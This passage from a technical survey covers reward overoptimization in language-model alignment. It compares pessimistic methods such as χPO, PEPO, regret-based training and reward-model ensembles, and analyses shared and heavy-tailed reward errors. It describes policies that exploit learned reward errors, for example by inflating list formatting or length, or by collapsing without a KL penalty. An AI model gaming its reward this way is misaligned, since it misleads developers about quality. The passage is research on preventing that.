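The bias term grows with β and the overoptimization term shrinks, so the best value is β = s/√C(π*) up to a constant, where the three terms are equal. A developer can estimate C for any given policy by sampling responses from it and computing the probability ratios. But choosing the comparator requires knowing each candidate policy's average true reward J, which nobody can measure. Huang and colleagues prove that, when the policies come from a suitable class of reward models, a single β is good for every comparator at once, but they say it is unclear how to find that β from data.

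Without this knowledge, one can set β = s. The bracket in the theorem then becomes s·(√C + C + 1), so the bound grows with C instead of √C. For C = 100, the bracket is 111s instead of 30s, and achieving the same bound as before takes about 14 times as many comparisons.

Suppose s = 0.01, β = s and the constant is 1. The trained policy is at most 0.03 worse than the reference policy, which has C = 1, and at most 0.14 worse than any policy with C = 10. For a policy with C = 10,000, the bound is about 100, which is too large to be useful. If excellent answers are very rare in the reference policy's output, the guarantee does not ensure that training will find them.

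Even s is not fully known, because it contains R, the range of the true reward. In practice, developers try several values of β and compare the resulting models. Good results then depend on the quality of that comparison as well as on the theorem.

### The convexity objection to DPO with imitation

Liu and colleagues' RPO, which adds an imitation term to DPO, has a single-policy guarantee that assumes a convex class of rewards. Huang and colleagues show by a counterexample that the guarantee can fail without that assumption.

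The main part of the example has one prompt and four possible responses, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. For n = 100 comparisons, the reference policy produces *a* 50% of the time, *b* and *c* 0.5% each, and *d* 49%. The class contains two reward functions, which both assign 0.5 to *a* and 0 to *d*. One assigns 1 to *b* and 0 to *c*, and the other swaps those two values. Suppose *b* is the good response.

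There is a 13% chance that neither b nor c appears in any of the 100 comparisons. Both reward functions then explain the data equally well, and the fitting procedure may pick the wrong one. If it does, DPO with β = 0.1 writes the worthless response c 60% of the time and lowers the probability of a from 50% to 40%, even though a is the best response in the data. Researchers have often seen DPO lower the probability of preferred responses in this way. The average true reward under DPO is 0.20, compared with 0.255 for the reference policy and 0.5 for always writing a. With the same wrong reward function and β, χPO writes a 93% of the time and c 3% of the time, for an average of 0.47.

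The imitation term doesn't help here because its loss is the same for both candidate policies. They differ only in having b and c swapped, and the reference policy writes b and c equally often. A convex class would also contain the average of the two reward functions, which gives b and c 0.5 each. RPO would select that average because the best achievable value is lowest under it. The resulting policy writes a 97% of the time and c only 1% of the time.

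On this prompt alone, raising β to about 0.2 would limit DPO's shortfall to 0.08. Huang and colleagues therefore add a second prompt, on which the best response leads by only about 0.075 points when n = 100, and a large β makes the policy give the responses almost equal probability. With both prompts, no choice of β makes RPO's shortfall shrink faster than 1/log n, whereas χPO's shrinks like 1/√n. Going from 100 comparisons to a million divides 1/log n by 3 and 1/√n by 100.

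The counterexample is narrow because it requires a tie that the fitting procedure resolves badly and a class too small to represent indifference between b and c. A large neural network can probably represent something close to that average, so RPO may behave better in practice than in the example. Still, the example shows that Liu and colleagues' theorem can't be extended to neural networks just by dropping the convexity condition.

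### Data from an unknown policy

χPO's guarantee assumes that the reference policy wrote the compared responses. Developers often use other data. In UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset, the responses come from a pool of models that includes GPT-4, whose probabilities outsiders cannot obtain. The ratio π/π_ref then no longer measures how well the data cover a policy, and χPO can penalize the wrong responses.

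*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali et al., 2026) demonstrates this with an example of three possible responses. The best response made up 93% of the data but had a probability of 0.025% under the reference policy. χPO treated that response's high estimated reward as unreliable and chose a worse one.

Their own method, PEPO, instead estimates uncertainty from disagreement among policies. It splits the comparisons into L separate parts and trains one policy on each, using a slightly more cautious version of the DPO loss. After a correction that puts the policies on a common scale, it weights each response by the lowest probability any policy assigns to it, so a response scores well only if all the policies support it. To sample exactly from the result, PEPO draws a response from one of the policies and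 accepts it with a probability equal to the response's weight divided by the rescaled probability that policy gives it. This can take many attempts if the policies disagree strongly.

Barla and colleagues prove that the shortfall is at most about

√( C(π*) · exp(R) · |X| · |A|² · log(1/δ) / n ),

where |X| is the number of prompts, |A| is the number of possible responses, and C now refers to the policy that actually wrote the data. Nobody needs to know that policy or C(π*). The shortfall is again in reward minus the KL penalty, so β is part of the goal and not something to tune.

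The proof covers only the tabular case, in which prompts and responses form a finite list and the model learns about each entry separately. With 1,000 prompts and 100 responses to each, |X|·|A|² is already 10 million. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are more than 10^900 possible responses of 200 tokens. For the 1,000-prompt example with δ = 0.05, the theorem also requires 67 policies, while the main experiments used two or three.

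Those experiments trained models on UltraFeedback and had an automatic judge compare their answers with the initial model's on AlpacaEval 2.0. For speed, they combined the policies' probabilities token by token, which only approximates the procedure in the theorem. At each method's best stage of training, PEPO won 76.1% of comparisons with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, χPO won 70.7%, and DPO with imitation won 69.7%. With a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the win rates were 87.2%, 82.8% and 72.4%. This suggests that ensemble disagreement is a useful signal when the data come from other models, but neither the tabular theorem nor the theorem behind χPO applies to these runs. Barla and colleagues list a guarantee for general policy classes with an unknown data source as an open problem.

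## What pessimism costs in experiments

With DPO's standard settings, models trained with χPO and DPO wrote summaries of about equal quality, so χPO's form of pessimism did little harm. Other forms have done worse than the ordinary training they were supposed to improve on. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, whose uncertainty set is a ball around the learned reward, training for the worst-case value performed worse than two standard methods. Wang and colleagues argue that a policy should instead minimize its worst-case regret, and their method for doing so outperformed both standard ones.

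### Worst-case value and worst-case regret

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, with learned rewards of 1 and 0, and these two numbers may be wrong by a total of 2. Let p be the probability of the first response. The average learned reward is then p. An adversary who wants to lower the policy's true value will spend the whole error budget on whichever response the policy writes more often, so the worst-case value is

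p − 2 · max(p, 1 − p).

This is −1 for a policy that always writes the first response. It is highest, at −0.5, for a policy that writes each response half the time. The learned ranking has no influence on that policy, even though human comparisons provide a ranking.

Regret depends only on the first response's lead over the second. The learned lead is 1, and errors that total 2 can put the true lead anywhere between −1 and 3. If it is 3, the policy loses three points whenever it writes the second response. If it is −1, the policy loses one point whenever it writes the first. The worst-case regret is therefore the larger of

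3(1 − p) and p,

which is smallest at p = 0.75.

| Probabilities of the two responses | Worst-case value | Worst-case regret | Average reward if the learned rewards are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.75 and 0.25 | −0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The size of the set also affects the two targets differently. With an error budget below 1, the ranking of the two responses is certain, and both targets lead to always writing the first. At a budget of 1.1, maximizing the worst-case value already gives an even split, while minimizing the worst-case regret gives the first response about 95%. Even at a budget of 10, minimizing regret gives the first response 55%.

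For longer lists of responses, Wang and colleagues show that the policy with the highest worst-case value splits its probability equally among some number of top-scoring responses. The policy that minimizes regret gives each response below the top a probability proportional to how far its learned reward exceeds a threshold, and gives the top response the rest. They also prove that if the learned reward ranks every response correctly, the regret policy's true reward is at least as high as that of the worst-case-value policy with the same budget. This result is modest, because always choosing the top response would do at least as well as either policy when the ranking is correct.

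Regret also has a theoretical drawback. Pessimism was attractive mainly because its guarantee needed good coverage of only one policy, the comparator. In Wang and colleagues' bound for regret, the shortfall depends on how the comparator differs from every policy that would be optimal under some reward in the set. If those policies resemble the comparator, the bound can be tighter than the one for worst-case value. But if even one of them relies on responses that are rare in the data, the bound can be large no matter how well the data cover the comparator.

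### The benchmark

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct using the opening messages of conversations in HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic, as prompts. For each prompt, the policy wrote 16 responses of up to 128 tokens, and a reward model with about 184 million parameters scored them. A larger reward model from another developer supplied the held-out reward on 512 prompts outside the training set. Each run lasted 300 updates with no KL penalty, and the results are averages over five random seeds.

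No people judged the responses, and the held-out judge was not entirely separate from training. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the training reward model on 20,000 pairs of responses labelled by the judge, which raised the two models' agreement on 5,000 other pairs from 73.6% to 85.7%. The scores below therefore measure how highly each method's responses were rated by a judge whose labels had helped train the reward model.

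The two standard methods differ in which responses they reinforce. PPO (proximal policy optimization) trains an extra network to predict the reward and reinforces responses whose reward is higher than predicted. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) reinforces responses whose reward is higher than the average for the 16 responses to the same prompt.

The regret method is GRPO with a bonus added to the learned reward. An adversary can cause the most regret by raising the true reward of a high-scoring response that the policy rarely produces, so the bonus goes to such responses. The simple version gives the whole bonus to one of the 16 sampled responses. The final version spreads it over all of them and lets the error budget grow with the policy's KL divergence from the initial model. Both versions replace a response's tiny probability with its share of the probability among the 16 and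 rescale the budget by a rule of thumb, so the algorithm is based on the closed-form solution but does not implement it exactly.

The table gives each method's highest held-out reward, as an improvement over the initial model, with the learned reward and the KL divergence at that point.

| Method | Peak held-out reward | Learned reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case regret, final version | 1.43 | 2.53 | 32.5 |
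| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 | 38.8 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 | 27.2 |
| Worst-case regret, simple version | 1.17 | 2.42 | 29.1 |
| Five reward models, average minus variance | 1.00 | 2.66 | 36.2 |
| Five reward models, average | 0.94 | 2.55 | 33.3 |
| Worst-case value | 0.79 | 2.55 | 33.3 |

The simple regret version is the closest match for the worst-case-value method. It scored 0.38 higher than that method but did not beat PPO or GRPO. The regret method beat ordinary training only with both the spread-out bonus and the growing budget. The two rows with five reward models use rules that Hahami and colleagues derive from a single formula. Subtracting the variance helped slightly in those rows, but both ensembles used smaller networks than the single reward model and scored lower than it did.

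Wang and colleagues interpret the 0.79 as excessive caution. The two-response example supports that reading in principle, but the other columns fit it less well. A policy that had merely spread its probability too evenly should have a low learned reward. At its peak, however, the worst-case-value policy had practically the same learned reward as the best regret policy and had moved just as far from the initial model. The judge still scored its responses much lower. One possible reason, which the experiment does not test, is that the adversary attacks the responses the policy writes most often, so training pushes the policy towards unusual ones that the reward model may overrate.

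Wang and colleagues suggest comparing the training reward model with the held-out judge on a small pilot sample and using their average disagreement as a first guess for the budget, which sets the size of the set. They then tuned the remaining settings by the judge's scores. They describe a search over at least 35 combinations of settings for the regret method, but none for the worst-case-value method, which used a fixed budget. With a budget of zero, that method would reduce to GRPO, which reached 1.27, so 0.79 reflects one particular budget and not worst-case training in general.

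The set's shape also matters. The ball treats an error in a common response as just as plausible as an error in a response unlike anything in the data, much as an unstructured ball in H-infinity control can include plants that could never occur. The sets that Zhan and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues build from comparisons are narrow where data are plentiful. The benchmark is evidence against this particular ball but provides little evidence about those sets.

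Wang and colleagues also varied the quality of the reward model. The methods performed similarly with a reward model that agreed with the judge on 95.2% of pairs, but differed more with the original, which agreed on 73.6%. Robust training has little to correct when the learned reward is already nearly right.

### Experiments in which pessimism helped

In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) make the reward model itself pessimistic. They start with an ordinary reward model and continue training it against best-of-64 sampling. Each update lowers the score of the sampler's chosen response relative to that of a response from the reference policy, while still training the model to predict people's recorded choices. Liu and colleagues derived RPO from a similar adversarial objective, but with a KL penalty that Xu and colleagues leave out.

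The experiments tested the method on the TL;DR summarization data, using Pythia models with 1 billion parameters for both policy and reward. Another language model, Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, compared the policies' summaries with human ones. The table shows how often it rated summaries from policies trained with PPO above the human ones.

| Reward used in training | With KL penalty | Without KL penalty |
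|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 7.2% |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 40.8% |

Without the KL penalty, the ordinary reward led to a collapse, but the pessimistic reward did not. This is strong evidence that the extra training removed errors that PPO would otherwise have exploited. It is much weaker evidence of better summaries, because the ordinary reward with a KL penalty did almost as well, at 40.2%. In direct comparisons, the judge preferred the pessimistic policy to this KL-penalized policy 57.2% of the time, but preferred it to a DPO policy only 50.1% of the time. Combining the pessimistic reward with the KL penalty lowered the score by about four points.

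The successful policy had a KL divergence of 114 from the reference policy, compared with 9.2 for ordinary training with a penalty. Best-of-64 sampling can produce a divergence of at most about 3.2 from the policy it samples, so the pessimistic reward still worked far outside the region where an adversary had optimized against it. The guarantee that Xu and colleagues prove covers only best-of-n sampling policies, so it does not apply to these PPO runs.

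With best-of-n sampling, replacing the ordinary reward with the pessimistic one raised the win rate from 28.4% to 38.2% at n = 16 and from 34.2% to 36.8% at n = 128. The win rate under the ordinary reward was still rising with n, so there was no visible overoptimization. The gain at n = 16 probably came from something else, such as a generally better reward model.

In a second task, models had to continue film reviews in a positive tone. The model that had labelled the preferences also scored the results, so the true reward was known. The pessimistic method scored 98.3 and DPO 95.0. Over two random seeds, the pessimistic method averaged 96.1 and DPO again scored about 95. The pessimistic method's average implies that its second run scored about 93.9.

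In this method, the size of the uncertainty set corresponds to the weight on the adversarial term relative to the prediction loss. The theorem gives a formula for this weight, based on the number of comparisons and the range and variety of possible rewards. Xu and colleagues instead set it to 0.1, citing the DPO paper, where 0.1 is the weight on the KL penalty and does not measure how wrong the reward model might be.

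*Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism* (Gupta, Fisch and colleagues, 2025) also sets a policy against an adversary, but this adversary controls a preference model. The model takes two responses and predicts which one people would prefer, so it doesn't need to assume the Bradley-Terry formula. While the policy learns to win comparisons, the adversary shifts the preference model against the policy's current responses, but the model must still fit the data. A simpler variant does the same with an ordinary reward model.

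Gupta and colleagues trained models to summarize documents and to act as helpful assistants, then used Gemini 1.5 Flash to compare the responses with those of the reference policy. Both pessimistic methods scored higher than DPO and REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, and further training did not reduce their scores. The baselines needed a strong KL penalty to avoid overoptimization, and that penalty also limited how much they could improve. Gupta and colleagues tuned every method, including their own, for the best result from the Gemini judge. This makes the comparison fairer than one with untuned baselines, but it means they also used the judge's scores to help choose the amount of pessimism.

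Pessimism wasn't necessary for a high score on the assistant task. A method with a preference model and no pessimism won about as often, but its responses were much longer and odder. A win rate from one automatic judge may not reflect such differences.

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) applied pessimism when choosing among finished responses, without further training the language model. They generated up to 512 answers to each problem with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and used a reward model to select one. To detect unfamiliar answers, they trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of typical answers. They used the network's squared prediction error as the uncertainty estimate and subtracted a multiple of it from the learned reward to get the pessimistic score.

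They trained the small network only on answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but also tested it on harder mathematics and a mixed set of reasoning tasks. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when choosing from 512 candidates.

| Basis for choosing | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward | 71.5 | 8.5 | 1.7 |
| Learned reward minus penalty | 81.1 | 10.1 | 11.0 |
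| Penalty alone | 80.3 | 11.9 | 22.1 |

On GSM8K, the learned reward peaked at 79.3% with fewer than 512 sampled answers, while the pessimistic score peaked at 82.6%. The penalty would therefore have gained about three points for a developer who knew when to stop sampling and nearly ten for one who always sampled 512 answers, so much of its benefit comes from not having to know the stopping point.

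On the two harder sets, ignoring the reward model worked best. The penalty succeeded there because the reward model's scores were misleading and familiarity was a safer guide. But familiar answers aren't necessarily correct. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it down to 996th, probably because the answer lacked the required ending. So some of the improvement may come from favoring answers in the right format.

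Yu and colleagues chose the size of the penalty by trying several weights on GSM8K. At 512 answers, accuracy rose from 71.2% with no penalty to 81.0% with a weight of 0.8, and was slightly lower with the penalty alone. They then had the small network predict the output of a random network instead of the reward model's representation, and accuracy at the same weight was only 74.9%. As in control engineering, the kind of error the designer allows for mattered as much as the amount. Small networks that predicted the representation more accurately did not give better results, because a very accurate one can also predict the representations of unfamiliar answers and then no longer flags them.

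Yu and colleagues also prove that the penalty helps in a simplified linear setting, with an advantage that grows at least as fast as √log N, where N is the number of answers. The proof relies on strong assumptions about the errors, and they did not derive the penalty weight they used from it.

None of these experiments used a set whose size came from a theorem. Wang and colleagues and Gupta and colleagues chose the size using the judge that also produced their results, Yu and colleagues used problems with known answers, and Xu and colleagues used a conventional value. A developer with such a judge could also use it to decide when to stop ordinary training, so a pessimistic method has to outperform ordinary training stopped that way. None of the four gives a tested way to decide how much pessimism is enough without a trustworthy judge.

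### A claim that conservatism backfires

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) make a more sweeping criticism in *Pessimism's Paradox*, claiming that conservative training makes later overoptimization worse. They trained Qwen3-14B with DPO at β = 0.31, 1.00 and 2.38. They trained each version further against the average of three learned reward models and tracked its accuracy on GSM8K. To score the damage, they divided the learned reward and the accuracy by their starting values, then added up any excess of the reward ratio over the accuracy ratio during training. The totals, in order of increasing β, were 31.1, 43.0 and 145.8.

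This is weak evidence. Three unrelated numbers would be in increasing order one time in six, yet the paper reports the correlation as statistically significant. The size of the last number is striking, but each setting was run only once.

The proposed mechanism is that a larger β reduces the policy's entropy (how varied its output is) and so drives it towards responses on which the reward models are unreliable. But Sahoo and colleagues measured almost identical entropy at all three settings, between 0.81 and 0.82, and the most conservative policy's entropy rose slightly during the second stage. Its responses were also closer to the reward models' training data than those of the other two policies, though the reward models disagreed about them slightly more. In the appendix's proof, entropy rises with β, which contradicts the proposition that the proof accompanies.

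The damage score has problems of its own. It ignores the stretches where the difference between the two ratios was negative, which made up most of the training. At the lowest β it fell to about −3 million, which suggests that one of the starting values was close to zero. β also set the strength of the penalty in the second stage, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of starting conservatively from that of continuing conservatively. A better test would use the same second stage for every policy, try many more values of β, and repeat each one several times.

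## Errors that reward models share and errors with heavy tails

An ensemble of reward models is a simple uncertainty set, with each model as a candidate for the true reward. The models often learn from the same comparisons and differ only in their random seeds. Where their scores for a response disagree, the set is wide, and a pessimistic rule such as taking the lowest score lowers that response's score.

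Suppose a response is worth 1 point and three reward models score it 2.9, 2.2 and 0.8. The lowest score is a valid lower bound on its true worth, as it always is when at least one model does not overrate the response. Now suppose a second response, also worth 1 point, scores 2.9, 3.0 and 3.1 because all three models reward a confident tone. The lowest score is 2.9 and the spread is small, so pessimism hardly lowers the score.

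Taking the lowest score also requires the models' scores to share a baseline, which human comparisons do not set. A model that happened to score every response ten points lower than the others would always set the minimum. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) therefore adds a small term to the training loss that pulls the two scores in each compared pair towards a sum of zero.

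### Why the scores cannot reveal a shared error

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, call any model that scores responses a judge, and split the score from judge j into three parts:

r_j(x, y) = r*(x, y) + b_j(x) + e_j(x, y).

The offset b_j depends only on the prompt, so it cannot change which response to that prompt scores highest. The error e_j varies between responses and averages zero over the responses being searched.

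Take any function h(x, y) that also averages zero. Add it to the true reward and subtract it from every judge's error. The scores become

(r* + h) + b_j + (e_j − h) = r* + b_j + e_j,

which is what they were before. That is the whole proof. The judges' disagreement, the correlations between their scores and the lowest score all depend on the scores alone, so they stay the same too. No calculation on the scores can tell the two cases apart, however many judges there are.

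For example, suppose half of a policy's answers are lists, and let h be half a point for lists and minus half a point for everything else. People might prefer lists by one point, or they might not care about the format while every judge scores lists one point too high relative to other answers. The judges' scores are identical in both cases, so telling the cases apart requires information from outside the ensemble.

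Control engineers could also run into shared errors. Ten Kalman filters with separate noisy sensors but the same wrong nominal model would tend to give similar wrong estimates. The engineers, however, can test the controller on the real plant.

### How much averaging removes

If every judge's error has variance σ² and any two errors have correlation ρ, the average error of J judges has variance

σ² · [1/J + (1 − 1/J) · ρ].

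If the errors of five judges have a pairwise correlation of ρ = 0.5, averaging their scores leaves 60% of one judge's error variance. The other 40% appears as disagreement among the judges. Even with an unlimited number of judges, half the variance would remain.

Search makes this worse because it favours responses that the ensemble overrates. Afrin and Shihab bound the effect for best-of-K sampling, with the ensemble's average score as the reward. Let z be the ensemble's average error on a response, with variance v, and assume that its tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's. In symbols, the average of exp(λz) is at most exp(λ²v/2) for every λ. The exponential of the largest of K errors cannot exceed the sum of all K exponentials, so for any positive λ

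average of the largest z ≤ (log K)/λ + λv/2.

The right-hand side is smallest at λ = √(2 log K / v), where it equals √(2v log K). So, apart from the offset, the selected response is overrated by at most √(2v log K) on average. The table gives this bound for K = 1,000, in standard deviations of a single judge's error.

| Judges | Correlation of errors | Error variance left | Bound on overrating |
|---|---|---|---|
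| 1 | – | 100% | 3.7 |
| 5 | 0 | 20% | 1.7 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 2.9 |
| Unlimited | 0.5 | 50% | 2.6 |

Five judges with independent errors would more than halve the bound. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, five judges lower it by less than a quarter, and adding more judges, however many, helps little.

The true reward lost by not picking the best of the K responses is at most twice the bound on overrating, but that limit is loose. In Afrin and Shihab's simulations with normal errors and up to 32 responses, overrating never exceeded 56% of its bound, and the loss of true reward never exceeded 12% of its bound.

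The result also holds for searches that use earlier scores to choose the next response, provided that the errors still average zero given everything the search has seen. Training a policy can easily break this condition, because it moves the policy towards responses that the whole ensemble overrates.

### Using outside measures of quality

Developers can't detect a shared error from the judges' scores alone, so they need another measure of quality, such as a stronger judge that played no part in training. The stronger judge's own errors distort the audit. If its score is r* + η, where η is independent noise with variance τ², subtracting that score from the other judges' scores adds −η to each judge's measured error. The audit therefore overstates the variance of the shared error by τ², while the measured disagreement between judges does not change.

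A second outside measure can remove this distortion. Suppose the two measures have noise η₁ and η₂, independent of each other and of the judges' errors. If z is the ensemble's average error, the two estimates of it are z − η₁ and z − η₂. Averaging their product removes every term except z², which leaves the true variance. In a simulation where the true value was 0.625, one measure gave estimates of up to 1.626 as the noise increased, while two gave estimates between 0.621 and 0.623.

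Real measures fit the assumption of independent noise less well. Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models, one based on Llama and the other on Mistral. Their scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts. Two measures that each equal the true reward plus independent noise should not be negatively correlated, so at least one of these was a poor guide to open-ended quality. Developers also most need a second measure on open-ended prompts, because these have no answer key.

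On the mathematics problems, Afrin and Shihab used an answer key and the Llama reward model as the two measures to compute an upper limit on the ensemble's error that would hold with a stated probability. The method was valid, but the limits were not useful. With only 80 pairs of answers, the allowance for sampling error was about 0.61, compared with a typical estimated variance of 0.017, so every limit was as large as the scoring scale permitted. They estimate that a useful limit would require about 100,000 pairs.

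### Shared errors in real models

If the errors of J judges have equal variance and pairwise correlation ρ, the judges' average is as accurate as the average of J/[1 + (J − 1)ρ] judges with independent errors. Five judges with ρ = 0.5 are therefore equivalent to about 1.7 independent judges. Adding more judges can never raise this number above 1/ρ, which is 2 in this case.

Afrin and Shihab found that four reward models from three families were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. They measured errors against a single held-out reward model, and noise in that model would make the shared error look larger than it is. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) avoided this problem by using items labeled by humans, although those labels can also be wrong. Its nine language-model judges had an average error correlation of 0.39 and were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. All nine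 were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

Using different model families helps somewhat. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling for online shops, found that 21 judges, each a combination of model and prompt, were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. Their errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. Even an unlimited number of judges with an error correlation of 0.34 would be equivalent to only 2.9 independent votes. The panel still outperformed each of its members. These judges chose labels instead of giving continuous rewards, and no policy was trained to exploit them, so the figures may understate the problem under optimization.

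In 2023, Eisenstein and colleagues had already studied how reward models behave when responses are optimized against them. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, varying only the random seed within a size, and fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model. On ordinary test data, the 25 reward models of a given size were almost equally accurate. But when two with different pretraining seeds scored the same 16 responses, their top-scoring responses differed more than half the time.

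This diversity improved the selection of summaries. A larger reward model compared the summaries selected by the biggest of these reward models with the initial policy's summaries. It rated the selected summary higher 85.3% of the time for a single reward model, 87.3% for an ensemble with different fine-tuning seeds and 90% for an ensemble with different pretraining seeds. The method of combining the ensemble's scores made little difference. The plain average was usually the best or close to it, and the minimum was generally worse than the alternatives.

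Some failures survived even in the more diverse ensembles:

- In the human comparisons for an assistant, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were lists. After training on the ensemble's average score, about half of the policy's answers were. The same happened when three of the five members each trained a policy alone.
- Summaries trained for general quality doubled in length and copied longer passages from the source. They also grew much longer with the individual members.
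- Summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers with every member, presumably because a summary that claims less contains fewer errors.

Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles capture uncertainty well near the boundary between better and worse responses but poorly far from the training data. Optimization moves the policy into that distant region, where all the members can extend the same pattern in the same wrong direction.

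The same thing has happened with judges from different developers. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a model in mathematics using the average verdict of four language models, including the model itself. Accuracy rose at first and then fell, while the average verdict kept improving.

A pessimistic rule, such as using the minimum score, also does not clearly help when the reward models share their errors. Afrin and Shihab had five reward models choose among 32 answers, written by a very small model, to each of 120 mathematics problems. Only 37% of the problems had any correct answer among the 32. Choosing by the average score gave a correct answer for 12 problems, choosing by the minimum gave 13, and using a single reward model chosen in advance gave 9. With so few successes, the difference between the average and the minimum is not meaningful. Across all possible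 subsets of the reward models, using all five instead of one raised the success rate by 2.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8.

### What a wrong reward does to the optimal policy

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, calculate what reward errors do when the policy is exactly optimal under the usual KL penalty. They start from the identity behind DPO, r = β log(π/π_ref) + β log Z. Averaging it over responses from π, then over responses from π_ref, and subtracting gives

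gain in average r = β · [KL(π ‖ π_ref) + KL(π_ref ‖ π)].

They also show how to estimate this gain without training anything. One samples responses from the reference policy and weights each in proportion to exp(r/β). The weighted average of any other reward, including the true one, estimates that reward's expected value under the optimal policy.

An error of e in a response's learned reward multiplies that response's weight by exp(e/β). Suppose the reference policy writes a worthless response 1% of the time and otherwise writes responses worth 1 point, which the reward model scores correctly. The table shows how much average true reward the policy loses as the worthless response's score rises.

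| Score of the worthless response | Loss with β = 0.2 | Loss with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1.2 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| 1.4 | 0.07 | 0.36 |
| 1.6 | 0.17 | 0.80 |
| 1.8 | 0.36 | 0.97 |

Halving β has the same effect as doubling the score's lead over 1. Monteiro Paes and colleagues describe the loss as growing exponentially with the error and with 1/β. The response's weight does grow this way, but the loss does so only at first, then levels off as the policy's probability of writing the worthless response approaches 100%.

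They also prove that, in general, the loss is at most a constant times the standard deviation of the true reward times the root-mean-square error under the reference policy. If all rewards lie between −1 and 1, that constant can be as large as exp(2/β)/β. This is about 7 for β = 1 and about 5 billion for β = 0.1, so the bound is of little use for training with a weak penalty.

Their result on ensembles uses the same limit. It treats each reward model as an independent draw from the models a training procedure could produce. As the ensemble grows, the true reward of a policy trained on its average score approaches that of a policy trained on the procedure's average model. The gap shrinks like 1/√n for n models. Ensembles therefore provably solve the problem if the procedure's average model equals r*. Otherwise, the policy converges just as reliably to one that exploits the remaining bias.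 In Afrin and Shihab's terms, that bias is the shared error, and training more models with new random seeds does not remove it.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested how close training comes to the computed optimum. They used a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model for summarization and the 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model for safe responses to prompts designed to elicit harmful ones. Best-of-n sampling came close to the highest possible learned reward at every KL divergence, but it needed almost 10,000 responses per prompt at the highest divergences. PPO, GRPO and DPO were "substantially below" the optimum at every divergence tested, even after an extensive search for good settings.

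A better optimizer would not necessarily produce better responses. It would come closer to the optimum of the learned reward, and so would also exploit that reward's errors more fully.

### Heavy-tailed errors

The √(2v log K) bound for ensembles assumes that very large errors are extremely rare. That assumption fails if errors have heavy tails, meaning that the chance of an error above x falls more slowly than any exponential. For example, if that chance is 1/x² for every x above 1, the largest of 1,000 independent errors averages about 56, and the largest of a million averages about 1,800. For normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, the averages are 3.2 and 4.9.

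*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the KL penalty offers no protection when the learned reward is heavy-tailed. For any such reward, there are policies with an arbitrarily high average learned reward and a KL divergence from the reference policy arbitrarily close to zero.

The construction is simple. With the 1/x² tail, errors above a million have a probability of one in a trillion under the reference policy. Let the new policy raise this to 0.00001 and otherwise leave the proportions unchanged. The average learned reward rises by at least 0.00001 times a million, or 10 points. In fact it rises by about 20, because errors above a million average two million with this tail. The KL divergence is approximately

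0.00001 · [log(0.00001 / 0.000000000001) − 1] ≈ 0.00015.

Errors further out in the tail can add the same 20 points with an even smaller KL divergence, about 0.0000002 if errors above a billion are given a probability of 0.00000001. If the learned reward were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a KL divergence of 0.00015 could raise its average by at most 0.017. The χ² divergence, however, is about 50 for both heavy-tailed policies.

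Only one response in 100,000 changes, so the average true reward stays almost the same. The policy does little harm, but its huge learned reward reflects no improvement. The result would look perfect to a developer who relied on the KL divergence and the learned reward.

The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Training learns from responses sampled from the policy, and a response with a probability of one in a trillion would probably never appear. Kwa and colleagues also note that the outcome depends on training dynamics. The pessimism proofs in earlier sections avoid the problem by assuming that all rewards lie within a known range, which rules out heavy tails.

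*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces the KL penalty with the Rényi divergence, a family of measures that includes the logarithm of the coverage coefficient. It proves that a limit on this divergence also limits the gain in a heavy-tailed reward. The proof covers tails that fall like exp(−x^θ) with θ below 1. These tails fall more slowly than any exponential but much faster than 1/x², so the guarantee does not cover the million-point example.

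### Independence and light tails

Kwa and colleagues also show that weakening the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit if the error and the true reward are independent, both have light tails, and the true reward has no upper limit. This positive result requires independence, unlike their negative result for the KL penalty.

Kwa and colleagues give an example in which selecting for high scores fails even though no tail is heavy. Let the true reward be normal with a standard deviation of 1. Responses with a true reward between −1 and 1 have normal errors with a variance of 4, and all other responses have no error. The errors average zero at every level of true reward. Yet a very high score almost always comes from a mediocre response with a large error, because a response whose true reward is that high is much rarer. Kwa and colleagues state that the average true reward of the selected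 responses returns to 0 as the required score rises. It actually approaches 1, without exceeding it, because the best of the noisy responses need the smallest error to reach the required score.

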